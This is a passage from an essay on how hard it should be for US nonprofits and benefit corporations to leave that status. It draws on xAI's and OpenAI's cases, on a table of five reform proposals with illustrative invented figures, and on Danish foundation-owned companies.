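A benefit corporation must also report on its performance every year. The statute lets the company assess itself against an outside standard, without an audit, although The Decoder wrote that an outsider would have to assess xAI's compliance. MediaPost reports that xAI failed to deliver its annual reports. If xAI's financial year ended in December, the first report was due at the end of April 2024, only weeks before the company dropped its benefit corporation status.

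A month after the change, xAI began running dozens of gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, later sued it over alleged air pollution. The old status would probably not have prevented this, because the company's neighbours had no right to enforce it.

*Attorney General Regulation of Hybrid Entities as Charitable Trusts* (Wexler, 2013) concludes that benefit corporations rarely hold their property in charitable trust. An attorney general can therefore seldom use charity law against them, and xAI could give up its benefit corporation status without endowing a charity. OpenAI had to negotiate with two states and leave a charity holding shares worth $130 billion. The nonprofit form made leaving considerably more expensive, even under the weak American rules. OpenAI's own public benefit corporation can't simply copy xAI, because it needs the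 nonprofit's approval to change its mission as long as the nonprofit keeps its special shares.

### Five changes to American law

The table takes five proposals to make it harder for American nonprofits to give up their nonprofit status and applies each one separately to the nursing home with an even chance of an unpoliced conversion. The manager keeps the night shift only if the insider share, k, is below 0.6. The size of each effect is invented.

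| Proposal | Assumed effect | k |
|---|---|---|
| No reform | c = 0.5, d = 0.4, s = 1, p = 0 | 0.70 |
| State consent in place of notice | p rises to 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Independent valuation | s falls to 0.5 | 0.45 |
| A successor charity with its own board | s falls to 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Directors with no stake in the affiliate | c falls to 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Wider rights to sue | d falls to 0.3, p rises to 0.2 | 0.55 |

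If a conversion requires the attorney general's consent, it can't close when officials do nothing. Suppose an attorney general's office objects to half of all bad conversions, sues over a fifth of those and wins half of its lawsuits. Without a consent requirement, it stops only 5 bad conversions in 100. With one, it would stop 50, minus any that a court allowed on appeal. Requiring consent seems the most valuable of the five reforms because it helps even an office that can't afford a long lawsuit.

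But it also gives officials more power to bargain for things the charity doesn't need. New York took most of the proceeds from Empire Blue Cross, and Pennsylvania's attorney general protected local jobs at Hershey. Requiring officials to publish their reasons and allowing appeals to a court would make such bargains harder to hide. An office with the equivalent of half a full-time lawyer might also approve everything submitted to it.

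Independent valuation works best for ordinary businesses. A valuer can compare a nursing home with similar homes that sold recently, and a state can ask for competing bids. OpenAI's old claim on profits above the caps had no close comparison. In the earlier illustration, two honest valuers could have put it at $10 billion and $400 billion, depending on the assumed chance of enormous profits. Publishing the valuation would at least let outsiders examine the assumptions. When the value is this uncertain, the charity can also protect itself by taking shares, as in the Health Net deal.

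When a successor charity has its own board, insiders lose the seats and salaries they might otherwise arrange for themselves. That lowers s only a little, but it also gives control of the money to people with no loyalty to the old business. In its petition, the San Francisco Foundation asked for something similar at OpenAI.

If the charity is supposed to control the business as well as spend its money, a separate board may know too little about the company. Thomsen and Degn found that 27 per cent of Danish charters required some overlap with the company's board or management, presumably to keep the foundation informed, while 11 per cent required separation. Separation alone would not have made OpenAI's outside directors effective in 2023, because they often lacked information. They also needed their own staff and a right to the company's information.

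Barring directors from holding a stake in the affiliate should make conversions less likely, because the people who vote on them would no longer profit. The Danish code is less strict, recommending that foundation directors receive fixed pay without bonuses and that the foundation disclose what each of them earns, including from its companies. A strict ban at OpenAI would also have to cover stakes in its suppliers and major customers. But it would not cover employees, who helped to reverse the board's decision in 2023 without having a vote.

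Wider rights to sue would help with everyday self-dealing as well as conversions. California already allows directors and certain others to sue, and reformers could extend that right to donors and customers, as Hansmann wanted. The effect in the table depends on people using the right, and few did in the states he studied. Policing pay and perquisites alone would not be enough here. With an unpoliced conversion still likely, d would have to fall by half, to 0.2, just to bring k down to 0.6.

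### What a stricter exit would cost

*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) found that foundation-owned companies did at least as well as similar companies owned by families or investors. The study used data from 2001 to 2020 on 296 listed companies, 97 of them controlled by foundations. Its results count against the usual objection to making exit harder, which is that investors will stay away and managers will grow complacent. The foundation-owned companies performed better in industries such as life sciences, where outsiders find quality hard to judge, as the contract failure theory would predict.

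Several foundations of this kind, including Carlsberg's and Novo Nordisk's, helped to fund the research. Schröder and Thomsen acknowledge that cause and effect are hard to separate, because founders choose this form for their own reasons and ownership rarely changes. The companies they studied were already large enough to be listed. The results are good evidence that a mature company can prosper under a foundation, but weaker evidence about whether a young laboratory could have raised billions of dollars under one.

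How much capital a company can raise also depends on whether its foundation must keep a majority of the share capital or only of the votes. In 2014 the Carlsberg Foundation's charter required it to own 51 per cent of the brewer's share capital, with some flexibility if the company needed it. Under a 51 per cent rule, a foundation that owned all of a $10 billion company could let it issue about $9.6 billion in new shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had to keep only a majority of the votes, so its company could in principle raise far more by selling shares with few or no votes.

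Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies not listed on a stock exchange invested more and were more profitable than listed ones. They suggest that outside shareholders' demand for short-term earnings may be the reason. Companies that choose to list may differ in other ways, but the finding is a concern for OpenAI as it prepares to sell shares to the public.

A charter that forbids a sale can also trap a charity's wealth in a failing business. Foundations whose charters allowed a sale in a crisis had earned an average return of 0.3 per cent on their assets, compared with 4.7 per cent for the others. Perhaps the foundations in trouble were the ones that asked for permission to sell. If a board could never get that permission and the company failed, it might lose the money for its charitable work too. Danish law lets the authority change a provision that has become impossible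 to carry out or clearly inappropriate. That exception seems necessary, but boards can also cite it whenever a sale looks attractive.

Wider rights to sue increase the risk of nuisance suits. If a weak case would cost a charity $2 million to defend, the board may prefer to settle for $1 million, which leaves less money for the charity's work. Some plaintiffs may also want to hurt the charity. Musk was a major donor to OpenAI and the owner of a competitor, so a law that let large donors sue would have let him sue. Judges could screen cases early, but a competitor may be satisfied with the delay that even a dismissed suit causes.

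The hardest drawback to measure is how many founders would never start a nonprofit if they could not leave it. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) quotes a 2016 email that Musk wrote within a year of founding OpenAI, in which he said that making it a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" because it lacked urgency. When he started another AI company, he chose a form he could leave. According to Piedmont Exedra, when he was asked in court why he had never formed a nonprofit to build AGI, he replied that he had created OpenAI and added, "Why would I create another one?"

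Founders in Denmark have accepted much stricter terms, but PhiLab notes that Danish taxes historically discouraged building personal fortunes. Giving their companies to foundations may therefore have cost them less than it would cost an American founder today.

One compromise would be to let founders choose whether to adopt a lock when they set up a nonprofit. Those who expected to need outside capital could decline it, and donors could take that into account. But Hansmann wanted essentially the same rules for all nonprofits, rather than separate legal categories. A voluntary lock would also help only if donors noticed it, and many parents in the day care survey didn't know that their centre was a nonprofit.
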